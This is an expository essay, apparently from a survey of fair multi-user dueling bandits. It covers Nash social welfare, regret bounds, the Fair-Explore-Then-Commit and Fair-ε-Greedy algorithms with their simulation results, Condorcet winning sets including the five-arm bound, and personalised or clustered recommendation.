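The best-known argument for the product comes from Kaneko and Nakamura (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*. They assume that there is an "origin", an outcome that is among the worst for everyone, and measure each person's utility from there. As Ahmed and Ghasemi summarise the result, the product is then the only welfare function that satisfies four conditions:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
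- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: other options don't affect how two options compare.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which user holds which preferences.
- Continuity: a tiny change in the options doesn't produce a jump in the ranking.

A common zero allows comparisons that Arrow's theorem rules out. The office can compare the factors by which a change multiplies each person's utility, because these factors don't depend on the units. According to the *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018), rescaling one person's utility doesn't change the ranking by product, but moving that person's zero can. The ranking by sum can change when one person's utility is rescaled, but not when their zero is moved.

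The user score has no such origin, since a user may still like a playlist that scores 0. Different arms can also score 0 for different users. In the example with four and six people, each arm scores 0 for one group and 1 for the other. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) instead follows Nash in setting the zero at the outcome people get if they fail to agree, and calls an outcome unfair if it leaves anyone without a gain.

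Where zero utility is set can decide whether the minority gets any playing time. If both groups always pick their own playlist, the user scores lead to a 40–60 split. But suppose zero is set at silence, and everyone gets 80 percent as much utility from the other group's playlist as from their own. Then maximizing the product of utilities gives the majority all the playing time. Kaneko and Nakamura's theorem therefore doesn't justify multiplying user scores unless a score of 0 is about equally bad for everyone.

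Anchoring utilities at the top suggests adding them instead of multiplying them. Peitler weakens Nash's independence condition so that it applies only when removing options leaves everyone's best possible outcome unchanged. With the other requirements, this leads to a sum of normalised utilities. The user score fixes the top of each person's scale, so it resembles the utilities in Peitler's theorem more than those in Kaneko and Nakamura's, although it comes from choice frequencies and has no fixed bottom.

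Multiplying the scores also gives a lot of power to users who never waver. Suppose 18 listeners share a favourite playlist but pick a second playlist over it 45 percent of the time, so the second playlist scores 0.9 for each of them. A 19th listener always picks the second playlist. Adding the scores gives the second playlist no time, but multiplying them gives it 53 percent of the time. If the 19th listener wavered as much as the others, multiplying would give it no time either.

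### A fair lottery with unfair days

An even lottery over A, B and C gives each listener an expected score of 0.53, but on any given day one listener has a score of 1, another 0.4 and the third 0.2. The product of these scores is 0.08 every day, the same as if the office always played A. The lottery improves the product only because Ahmed and Ghasemi average each user's scores before multiplying. They mention work on reinforcement learning by Fan and colleagues that reverses the order and maximises the expected product. By that measure, the lottery would be no better than always playing A.

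The objection matters most when there are few rounds. In a five-day week, the lottery leaves each listener with a 13 percent chance of never hearing their favourite. Playing A, B and C in rotation would avoid this and give everyone the same share in the long run. But Ahmed and Ghasemi compute regret separately for the lottery chosen in each round. A rotation plays one arm for certain each day, so it incurs regret of about 0.07 per day, while the lottery incurs none. This ranking seems wrong for an office with the same three people every day.

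Other researchers apply the welfare function over time. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, mention a measure that first adds up each user's utility over all rounds, under which a rotation does as well as a lottery. Another measure, Nash regret, uses a geometric mean over rounds, which a few very bad rounds lower more than they would an ordinary average. A listener in the rotation has an average score of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0.43. Ahmed and Ghasemi note that Nash regret is for systems that serve a different user each round, where it protects those who arrive early. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, show that exploring uniformly for a period and then running a standard algorithm makes Nash regret nearly as low as possible.

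Another approach treats fairness as a matter of who has a say, and only partly of what people get. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, imagine two children who both rank the seats of a car front, back right, back left. If one child always sits in the back right and the other alternates between the front and the back left, this may count as fair by a measure based on outcomes, even though only one child ever gets the front seat. They propose giving each of N users control of 1/N of the probability, which can go only to that user's favourites. They prove that maximising the product of users' chances of getting a favourite produces such a division.

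When users never waver, this is the same as multiplying user scores, because a user's expected score is then the chance of getting their favourite. The two can differ if users waver. In the original office, procedural fairness would divide the time among A, B and C and never play D, giving every listener an expected score of 0.53 instead of 0.8. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they value equal influence in itself. That is hard to defend if all three listeners would rather have D every day, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether they would.

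### Why the scores are expensive to learn

So far we have assumed that the office knows the scores. If it has to learn them from duels, it faces a problem that doesn't arise with a single user. Each score compares an arm with one user's favourite, so the office has to play that favourite to measure the score directly, even if everyone else dislikes it.

Ahmed and Ghasemi turn this into a lower bound on regret. For K arms, D users and T rounds, every algorithm has some problem on which its expected regret is at least of order

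T^(2/3) × min(K, D)^(1/3).

The proof constructs problems that are as awkward as possible:

1. One user, r, has a favourite, b, that scores 0 for everyone with a different favourite. If a lottery plays b with probability p, those users have utilities of at most 1 − p, so the product is at most 1 − p as well.
2. Some other arms score almost 1 for everyone. User r likes one of them slightly better than the rest. Against b, it wins almost half the time, and the others win less often by a small amount ε. Playing one of the others lowers r's score by 2ε, so each round costs about 2ε.
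3. Only duels against b show which of these arms is best. The probabilities for all other pairs are the same whichever arm it is.
4. Detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² duels per arm. The number of arms to check is half of M, where M = min(K, D) is the number of different favourites. The learner therefore needs about M/ε² duels against b, each of which costs about one half.

If the learner pays for these duels, its regret is of order M/ε². If it doesn't, its regret is of order εT, because it can't tell which arm to play. The problem is hardest when the two costs are equal:

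M/ε² = εT, so ε = (M/T)^(1/3) and the regret is about εT = M^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

With ten favourites and a million rounds, ε is about 0.02 and this formula gives 21,500. The constants in the proof are much smaller, so the guaranteed regret is only about 800. The growth rate is more informative. A run eight times as long has four times the regret.

With a single preference matrix, regret can grow as slowly as log T, because the favourite is also the arm the learner should play. A duel between the favourite and another arm adds only the other arm's shortfall to the regret, and this addition disappears as the learner settles on the favourite. But comparing log T with T^(2/3) exaggerates the difference, because the logarithmic guarantee holds for a fixed matrix and gets worse as its margins get smaller, while the T^(2/3) bound allows for margins that shrink as T grows. A worst-case bound for a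 single Condorcet winner is of order √(KT), so it is fairer to compare exponents of 1/2 and 2/3.

Involving several people doesn't by itself cause the difficulty. *Multi-Player Approaches for Dueling Bandits* (Raveh, Honda and Sugiyama, 2025) finds that several learners cooperating on the same dueling bandit can match the usual lower bound for long runs. The loss that Ahmed and Ghasemi attribute to fairness seems to come from having a separate reference point for each user. If the office added up the scores instead, b would still be worthless to most listeners and the only source of information about r, so the same argument would lead to T^(2/3). Ahmed and Ghasemi conjecture that the bound extends to other welfare functions that are sensitive to one user getting nothing.

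### Exploring first, then committing

Their first algorithm, Fair-Explore-Then-Commit, has three phases:

1. Find every user's favourite. The algorithm keeps a list of candidates for each user. It picks a user with more than one candidate left, duels two of that user's candidates in a batch, and records everyone's votes. Any user with a clear preference between the two drops the loser from their list. If the user it picked has no clear preference yet, the next batch is more than four times as large.
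2. Estimate the scores. The algorithm duels each favourite against every other arm L times. Everyone votes again, so users with the same favourite share the duels.
3. Commit. The algorithm computes the lottery with the highest product of estimated scores and draws both arms from it for the rest of the run.

The last computation is easy because the logarithm of the product is a sum of logarithms, and any local maximum of that sum is also a global maximum. The algorithm starts with a lottery that gives every arm equal probability, then repeatedly moves some probability to the arm that raises the sum fastest.

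The first two phases can take up much of the run. With ten users, ten arms and 200,000 rounds, the settings in Ahmed and Ghasemi's simulations imply a first batch of about 1,360 duels per pair. One batch for each of the 45 pairs would take 61,000 rounds. If the users have seven different favourites, the second phase then needs about 600 duels for each of 63 pairings, or another 38,000 rounds, so the users would spend almost half the run on experiments.

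The second algorithm, Fair-ε-Greedy, finds the favourites in the same way but spreads the rest of the exploration over the whole run. In round t, it explores with probability proportional to t^(−1/3), and otherwise plays the best lottery according to its current estimates. It can therefore correct poor early estimates of the scores, but not a mistake about someone's favourite, because it identifies favourites only in the first phase. It also has to recompute the lottery in almost every round.

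Both algorithms have the same upper bound on regret. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

KD/Δ² + D^(2/3) × K^(1/3) × M^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

where Δ is the smallest distance from one half in any user's matrix. The first term is the cost of finding the favourites. The second again balances two costs. Exploration takes about K × M × L rounds. Afterwards, each estimated score is off by about 1/√L, and the errors of D users can add up to a loss of D/√L per round. The two costs are equal when L = (DT/(KM))^(2/3), which gives the second term.

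The upper and lower bounds both grow as T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, but with ten users, ten arms and ten favourites, the upper bound's second term is still ten times the lower bound. A more basic problem is that the two bounds apply to different situations. In the lower bound's examples, some favourites win by margins below 1/T³, so KD/Δ² is far larger than T and the upper bound is meaningless. The lower bound also doesn't show that regret must grow as T^(2/3) when every user has a clear favourite. Ahmed and Ghasemi leave the gap to future work and expect that closing it will need an algorithm that doesn't separate finding the favourites from using them.

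### The cost of finding a favourite

The first-phase term KD/Δ² can be very large. With ten users and ten arms, it is 10,000 if Δ is 0.1 and a million if Δ is 0.01. The closest pair may be two arms that the user dislikes. Once the algorithm picks such a pair for a user, it keeps dueling them until one drops off that user's list, even though neither is the favourite.

Saad and colleagues show how many fewer comparisons the search can take for a single matrix. A learner can establish that w is the Condorcet winner by checking either that w beats every other arm or that every other arm loses to at least one arm, not necessarily w. The second method is better when w wins narrowly but the other arms lose clearly to one another, as in the four-arm example by Komiyama and colleagues. Saad and colleagues also count the comparisons needed to find those losses when the learner doesn't know where they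 are.

Showing that arm i loses to another arm takes duels for exploration and for certification. Suppose s of the K arms beat arm i by a margin of at least g. The learner has to try about K/s opponents to find one of them, which takes about K/(s × g²) duels. Confirming the loss with an error probability of δ takes about log(1/δ)/g² more. A larger s makes the search easier but may require accepting opponents with smaller margins, which take more duels to confirm.

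For example, let w beat each of 99 other arms with probability 0.51, and let each of those arms lose to five others with probability 0.9. With δ at 5 percent, checking that w beats the other arms takes about 30,000 duels per arm, or 3 million in total. Finding a clear loss for each arm instead takes about 125 duels, and confirming it takes about 19 more, for a total of about 14,000, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors.

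Their algorithm achieves the smaller of the two duel counts without knowing the margins in advance. They also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, this can't be improved in general. For any reliable algorithm and any matrix without ties, there is another matrix, with the same winner and key margins, on which that algorithm needs about that many duels in its longer runs. In simulations, their algorithm needed fewer duels than one that relies on comparisons with the winner. An older method that also looks for strong opponents was competitive at 64 arms, but the number of duels it needed grew much faster as the number of arms rose to 900.

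An office could run this search separately for each listener, but it would lose some of the benefit of collecting everyone's votes at once. The opponent that clearly beats playlist A for one listener may lose to it for another. In Ahmed and Ghasemi's tournament, by contrast, each duel can shorten several lists.

### If users gave ratings

Hossain and colleagues studied the same objective with numerical rewards. In each round, the algorithm plays one arm and observes every user's utility from it. Their versions of explore-first and ε-greedy also have regret of order T^(2/3). A third algorithm, based on upper confidence bounds, reduces this to order √T, up to logarithmic factors. It chooses the lottery that maximizes the estimated product plus a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

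With ratings, the learner can improve its estimate of an arm just by playing that arm, so it can concentrate on arms that may belong in the best lottery. With comparisons, it can't learn how user r feels about a good arm without also playing r's favourite. Regret of order T^(2/3) is therefore unavoidable in the worst case when user scores are learned from comparisons, whereas in Hossain's setting it is a weakness of particular algorithms. Exploration still burdens the users who rate poorly understood arms, and people find ratings hard to give, so the lower regret may come with less reliable data.

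Nobody knows how to compute the lottery in the √T algorithm efficiently for many users, because the bonus can create several local peaks. Jones, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022) proposed a faster method with regret of order √(DKT) + DK in *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*. The better growth rate can also take a long time to show. In their experiments, the regret of the algorithm from Hossain and colleagues still looked almost like a straight line after 500,000 rounds. The new method did better from about 25,000 rounds on, but could do worse in runs shorter than 10,000 rounds with few users and arms.

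Regret also depends on whether one uses the product or its D-th root, the geometric mean. Both are highest for the same lottery, but products of many scores are tiny, and so are the differences between them. For ten users with numerical rewards, Ahmed and Ghasemi report that Zhang and colleagues' tight bound for the geometric mean grows as T^(9/10) instead of √T. So slow growth in product regret is weaker evidence that users are satisfied than it seems.

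### What the simulations found

Ahmed and Ghasemi compared their algorithms with two alternatives. One runs the same two learning methods but maximises the sum of scores. The other, uniform over users, finds everyone's favourite and then plays the favourite of a randomly chosen user each round. In the main test, ten simulated users had random favourites among ten arms, and each favourite beat every other arm with a probability drawn evenly between 0.6 and 1. The averages over 30 runs were:

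| | Fair-Explore-Then-Commit | Fair-ε-Greedy | Sum of scores | Uniform over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 202 | 216 | 405 | 577 |
| Total score of the worst-off user | 70,546 | 71,798 | 47,101 | 73,568 |
| Average total score | 110,179 | 109,633 | 113,473 | 100,076 |
| Geometric mean of total scores | 107,370 | 106,950 | 103,756 | 98,668 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.118 | 0.116 | 0.200 | 0.088 |

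The sum has two versions, and each row shows the better one. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1. A coefficient of 0.118 means that two users' totals differ on average by about 24 percent of the mean.

Compared with maximising the sum, Fair-Explore-Then-Commit lowered the average score by 3 percent and raised the worst-off user's total by 50 percent. That seems a good trade if scores are comparable between users. Choosing a random user's favourite was slightly better for the worst-off user, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the average score was 9 percent lower. The two fair algorithms' regrets were too close to tell apart, given margins of error of 66 and 72.

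The regret figures are less informative than the others. They are based on the product of users' scores, so an algorithm that maximises the sum was likely to do badly. They also look small because multiplying many scores below 1 gives a small number (ten scores of 0.54 multiply to only 0.002). The fair algorithms had the lowest regret in all six combinations of users, arms and rounds that Ahmed and Ghasemi tried. But they didn't include an algorithm that looks for a Condorcet, Borda or von Neumann winner of the population matrix, so the tests don't show how much better algorithms do than these standard methods when they keep users' matrices separate.

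In a second test of 200,000 rounds, half or 70 percent of the ten users shared a favourite. As the majority grew, maximising the sum favoured it more, which lowered the worst-off user's total and increased inequality. The fair algorithms kept the worst-off user's total high and inequality low, and did better on both measures than picking a random user's favourite. That method plays the majority's favourite arm at least half the time and ignores compromises that might suit the others.

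In the sushi experiment, which treated clusters of people as users, the fair algorithms had the lowest regret with both five and ten clusters. With five, they also had the highest minimum and the lowest inequality. With ten, picking a random cluster's favourite did slightly better on those two measures, but its regret was much higher.

Ahmed and Ghasemi made this test easier by moving probabilities near one half out to 0.4 or 0.6. The favourites are much easier to find because every margin is then at least 0.1. The change also makes near-favourites look like worse compromises than they are. If 49 percent of a cluster preferred salmon to the cluster's favourite, salmon's score dropped from 0.98 to 0.8.

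The product also counts each cluster as one user, so a cluster of 3,000 people would have the same influence on the lottery as a cluster of 50. The results therefore concern fairness between types of taste. For the method to be fair to the 5,000 people individually, each cluster's utility would have to be raised to the power of its size before multiplying.

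## Offering several arms or a different arm to each user

So far, everyone has had to accept the same arm or the same lottery. That is unavoidable when a decision binds everyone, as with music from a loudspeaker in a shared room. If the listeners wear headphones, the office can offer a menu of playlists and let each listener pick one, or choose one for each listener. With three listeners, it could give each of them their favourite. A service with thousands of users may be able to offer only a few arms, and it may not know what each user likes.

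### Condorcet winning sets

A set of arms is a Condorcet winning set if, for every arm outside it, fewer than half of the users prefer that arm to everything in the set. Some papers also allow exactly half. A Condorcet winner is a winning set by itself. In the three-playlist cycle with rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, no single playlist is a winning set, but {A, B} is. The only playlist outside it is C, and only user 3 prefers C to both A and B. Likewise, {B, C} and {C, A} are winning sets.

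Elkind, Lang and Saffidine introduced the idea in 2011 and showed that the size of the set need only grow with the logarithm of the number of arms. If there are no ties, some arm beats at least half of the others. The set can be built by adding that arm, removing every arm it beats, and repeating with the rest until none remain, which takes at most nine steps for 1,000 arms. Every arm outside the set loses to a member of the set, so fewer than half of the users can prefer it to every member.

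A winning set can be much smaller than this method suggests, because different users can prefer different members. The population matrix doesn't record which preferences belong to the same user. Suppose C beats both A and B with probability 0.6. If the same 60 percent of users prefer C to A and to B, {A, B} is not a winning set. But the matrix is the same if 20 percent rank C first, 40 percent rank the arms A-C-B and 40 percent rank them B-C-A. Only 20 percent then prefer C to both, so {A, B} is a winning set. To tell these populations apart, a learner must link each user's answers or ask users to choose from three arms at once.

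### Why five arms are always enough

Vetta, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved that six arms are enough, however many arms and users there are. An earlier result by Jiang, Munagala and Wang had implied an upper bound of 32. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A Few Good Choices*, reduced the number to five, using a market model in which each user has their own prices for the arms. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a version of the proof that doesn't use the market model.

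The proof assumes that each user has a fixed ranking. Given any lottery over the arms, each user's ranking divides the scale from 0 to 1 into blocks, one per arm, ordered from least to most liked. Each block is as wide as the arm's probability in the lottery. With an even lottery over three playlists, user 1's blocks are C from 0 to 1/3, B from 1/3 to 2/3 and A from 2/3 to 1. For a threshold t between 0 and 1, we say that a user ranks an arm high if that user's block for the arm starts above t.

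1. **Choose the lottery.** For any t, there is a lottery for which at most a share 1 − t of users rank any given arm high. The lottery must use only the arms that the most users rank high, but which arms those are depends on the lottery itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some lottery meets this condition. No arm then does better than the average arm drawn from the lottery. For each user, the blocks that start above t have a total width of at most 1 − t, so on average at most a share 1 − t of users rank the drawn arm high.
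2. **Draw the set.** Draw k arms from this lottery. An arm covers a user if its block ends above t. The blocks that don't end above t have a total width of at most t, so one draw fails to cover a given user with probability at most t, and all k draws fail with probability at most t^k. On average, the draws therefore leave at most a share t^k of users uncovered, and at least one set must do as well as the average.
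3. **Count the objectors.** Suppose a user prefers an outside arm to everything in this set. If the set covers the user, the outside arm's block must start above t, so the user ranks it high. At most a share 1 − t of users do so, and at most a share t^k are uncovered.

The share of users who prefer any outside arm to the whole set is therefore at most

1 − t + t^k.

With a higher threshold t, fewer users rank the outside arm high but more are uncovered. The bound is smallest at t = k^(−1/(k−1)). For k = 5, t is about 0.669 and the bound is 0.331 + 0.134 = 0.465, below one half. For k = 4, the smallest bound is about 0.528, so the argument leaves open whether four arms are enough.

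*Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* (Colinot and Newman, 2026) adapts a still shorter proof to a related problem about directed graphs. For elections, the proof supposes that every set of k arms has a challenger that too many users prefer to the whole set. A fixed-point theorem then provides a lottery such that, if we draw k arms from it, their challenger follows the same lottery. The challenger can beat all k arms on a user's scale only if it lies above the threshold or all k arms lie below the threshold. The probabilities of these two cases again add up to at most 1 − t + t^k, which contradicts the supposition when k = 5.

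Both proofs show that a set exists without giving a quick way to find it. For a short list of arms, a computer can try every combination. Thirty arms, for example, form 142,506 sets of five.

### Whether three or four would do

Two arms are sometimes too few. Suppose a service has three genres, A, B and C, with ten playlists each. A third of the users rank the genres A-B-C, a third B-C-A and a third C-A-B. Within each genre, every user ranks the playlists in one of the ten rotations of a single order, and each third of the users is split equally among those rotations.

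If the service offers two playlists from genre B, two thirds of users prefer any playlist from genre A to both. If it offers one from A and one from B, the challenger is the playlist just before the chosen one in A's order. Nine tenths of users prefer it to the chosen playlist from A, and two thirds prefer all of genre A to genre B, so 60 percent prefer it to both. The same happens with any other pair of genres. One playlist from each genre is a winning set, because at most 30 percent of users prefer any given challenger to all three.

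With more playlists per genre, the 60 percent rises towards two thirds. Extensions of this example show that for sets of k arms, the share of users who prefer an outside arm can come arbitrarily close to 2/(k + 1). The table compares this with the proven guarantee:

| Arms in the set | Share preferring an outside arm, proven upper limit | Share that some populations approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% |
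| 3 | 62% | 50% |
| 4 | 53% | 40% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 33% |

The team that proved the limit of six conjectured that the last column gives the true worst case. If they are right, three arms would always be enough, but only just.

*MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026; originally titled *Is Four Enough?*) describes a computer search for counterexamples. Geist's *Finding Preference Profiles of Condorcet Dimension k via SAT* (2014) describes an earlier attempt, but its method required fixing the number of users in advance, and its search for a population that needs four arms did not finish in a reasonable time. *MILP the Gap* instead represents a population by the share of users with each ranking, so its results hold for any number of users.

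Their program chooses these shares, along with a challenger for every possible set, to make even the best set as unpopular as possible. With eight arms and sets of three, there are 56 sets, each with five possible challengers. There are 40,320 rankings, but the order of a user's bottom three arms makes no difference, which leaves 6,720 cases.

The search proved that three arms are always enough when the list has at most eight arms. For a list of eight, the worst-case share of objectors to a set of three is between 37.5 and 44.4 percent. Two arms are always enough for lists of up to five, but can fail for lists of six. In another version of the program, each arm represents an endless cycle of similar arms, like the playlists within a genre. With up to six such groups, the worst-case share of objectors to a set of three was exactly one half, as conjectured.

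Nobody has closed the gap between three and five for longer lists, and Zilberstein and colleagues still described the question as open in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Condorcet Winning Sets* lists finding a population that needs at least four arms as an unsolved problem. Colinot and Newman translated the search into a problem about directed graphs, but the simplest graphs, those with an arrow between every two points, apparently cannot produce such a population. ChatGPT gave them a proof of this that they call "inscrutable".

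More is known when users prefer whichever arm is closest to their ideal. If arms differ on one scale, such as volume, the median user's ideal is a winning set on its own. If they differ on two, such as tempo and loudness, *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (de Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) proves that four arms are enough for a winning set when users judge closeness by straight-line distance. The paper also finds that one can always choose a single arm that loses to no other by more than about two to one, whereas in a long cycle every arm can lose to another by a majority close to 100 percent.

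How users combine the two scales can matter. Some may add the differences in tempo and loudness, while others may care only about the larger difference. Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel proved that four arms are enough in both cases, though an earlier version of their paper had claimed that three were enough. De Azevedo and Hennebelle show that three are enough in both cases if the available arms are the users' own ideals, as when a department elects a committee from among its members.

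When users rank the arms at random, fewer arms are needed than in the worst case. With a few arms and very many users, any two arms will almost certainly be enough, because only about a third of the users prefer a given third arm to both. Lin and colleagues show that with a very long list of arms and a fixed but large enough number of users, there is typically an outside arm that about 1/k of the users prefer to every arm in the best set of k, so three arms are enough.

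The idea is to split N users into k equal groups and give each group an arm that all its members rank very high. A group has N/k members, so one of the K arms will usually be in roughly the top K^(−k/N) fraction of every member's ranking. More than N/k users could prefer an outside arm only if it ranked about that high for all of them, and such an arm is unlikely to exist even when K is very large.

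### What a winning set leaves out

A winning set can offer a large minority nothing it likes. Suppose 40 percent of users like jazz best, and the other 60 percent prefer any of three pop playlists to jazz. Within each group, a third of users rank the pop playlists P1-P2-P3, a third P2-P3-P1 and a third P3-P1-P2. No single arm is a winning set, but {P1, P2} is, because only a third of users prefer P3 to both and only 40 percent prefer jazz to both. {P1, jazz} is also a winning set, since only 40 percent of users prefer P3 to both and only 20 percent prefer P2 to both. {P1, jazz} gives 60 percent of users their favourite and {P1, P2} gives only 40 percent theirs, but the definition does not rank one set above the other.

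A menu with three places can still leave out jazz. The three pop playlists form a winning set, even though jazz listeners are more than a third of the users and could fairly claim one of the three places. Zilberstein and colleagues compared winning sets with a formal standard of fairness, under which a group that agrees on an arm deserves a share of the places in line with its size. A set can meet either requirement without meeting the other. But for lists of up to six arms, some set always meets both, and adding the fairness standard doesn't raise the worst-case share of objectors.

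A stricter threshold would protect smaller groups, but it requires more arms. Charikar and colleagues sketch a proof that every population has a set of k arms that keeps the share of objectors to 4.91/k or less. For a limit of 10 percent, 50 arms are therefore enough, and some populations need at least 19. The guarantee only covers groups that agree on an alternative. If 30 percent of users dislike every arm in the set but each wants something different, at most a few of them will prefer any one outside arm.

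The definition also assumes that users can ignore every arm in the set except their favourite. This makes sense for a menu, but not if the office plays A and B through loudspeakers on alternate days. Song and colleagues make a similar objection for large sets. If a conference accepts 20 papers, its organisers can't justify rejecting another by showing that most reviewers prefer their favourite accepted paper to it.

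They suggest comparing an outside arm with each user's t-th favourite in the set. For t = 2, they prove that 19 arms are enough to ensure that at most half of users prefer any given outside arm to their second favourite, and that some populations need at least five. For large t, the required number approaches 2t, so the outside arm is in effect compared with the middle of each user's ranking of the set.

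### Choosing an arm for each user

Personalisation can avoid a majority cycle. If the office knows who is wearing each pair of headphones, it can play A for user 1, B for user 2 and C for user 3. In the contextual dueling bandit that Dudík and colleagues introduced, the learner sees some information about the user, called the context, before each duel. A policy is a rule that assigns an arm to every context. With three users and four playlists, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible policies.

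Policies can be compared the same way as arms, by drawing a random user and letting them choose between the arms the two policies pick for them. In the original office, giving everyone their favourite beats playing D for everyone with probability 0.6, and beats playing A for everyone with probability (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.73. It also beats every other policy, so it is the Condorcet winner among policies, even if D is unavailable and the population has no Condorcet winner among the playlists.

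This depends on what the learner can observe and which policies it can use. If the three listeners share one account, they all have the same context, and without D the cycle returns. The same happens if the learner can identify them but may only use policies that play one playlist for everyone. Dudík and colleagues therefore aim for a von Neumann winner among the policies, which is a lottery over policies rather than over arms.

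Ten yes-or-no facts about a user produce 1,024 contexts, and with four arms there are 4^1024 policies, a number with more than 600 digits. That is far too many to treat each policy as a separate arm, or to run two bandit algorithms against each other as before, which would require storing and updating information about every policy. Dudík and colleagues' other methods instead use an ordinary classification program that takes the loss of each arm in each recorded context and finds the policy with the lowest total loss.

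The duels, computing time and memory these methods need grow only with the logarithm of the number of policies. Here that logarithm is about 1,420, and it grows in proportion to the number of contexts. A system can reduce it by allowing only simple policies, such as short decision trees, but then it may have to treat quite different users alike. Because these methods compare policies by their average performance over all users, small groups can lose out. If 97 percent of users prefer one policy's arm to a rival's with probability 0.52, the first policy wins even if the other 3 percent always prefer the rival's arm. A policy that served both groups well would beat both of these policies, but a short decision tree may not be able to express it.

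### Grouping users by their choices

When the available facts about users predict taste poorly, a system can group users by how they answer duels, so that users in the same group share their data. Suppose a service has 1,000 users and ten arms, and needs to estimate each of the 45 pairwise probabilities to within 0.1. At the error margin used earlier, this takes about 300 duels per pair, or 13,500 per user and 13.5 million in total. If the users fall into ten groups, and everyone in a group has the same preferences, the total drops to 135,000.

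The service also has to find out which group each user belongs to. In a favourable case, each group prefers one arm of a pair to the other with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, and the pairs divide the groups in half. Each pair then takes about 33 duels per user, and four pairs are enough to separate ten groups, so sorting takes about 132 duels per user, or 132,000 in total. The whole process takes about 267,000 duels, one fiftieth of what separate learning would take. If the probabilities are closer, at 0.6 and 0.4, each pair takes about 300 duels per user, which raises the total for sorting to 1.2 million.

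Putting a user in the wrong group can cause more regret than the saved duels would have. Suppose a group contains users like user 1, who ranks the playlists A-D-B-C, and users like user 2, who ranks them B-D-C-A. If the two types are equally common, D is the group's Condorcet winner, and everyone gets their second choice, with a regret of 0.1 per round. But if more than three quarters of the group are like user 1, A is the Condorcet winner, and users like user 2 get their least favourite playlist. Each of them has a regret of 0.4 per round, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. More data from the group won't help them, because it only makes the estimate of the majority's preferences more precise.

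Such a mistake is easy to detect if the system keeps a separate record for each user. The group's majority prefers A to B with probability 0.8, while user 2 does so with probability 0.1. The system can detect this gap of 0.7 after about six duels. Smaller gaps take longer to detect but usually matter less. If a user prefers A to D with probability 0.45 and the group does so with probability 0.6, the system would need about 130 duels to detect the difference, but the user loses only 0.05 per round by getting A instead of D.

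But a learner that has settled on A and only plays it against itself would never discover that user 2 is in the wrong group. It has to test other arms occasionally, even on users who are happy with A. Splitting users into too many groups is safer than splitting them into too few, since it wastes duels but doesn't leave anyone with another person's favourite. A menu with one arm for each group avoids much of the problem, because a misplaced user can pick a different arm.
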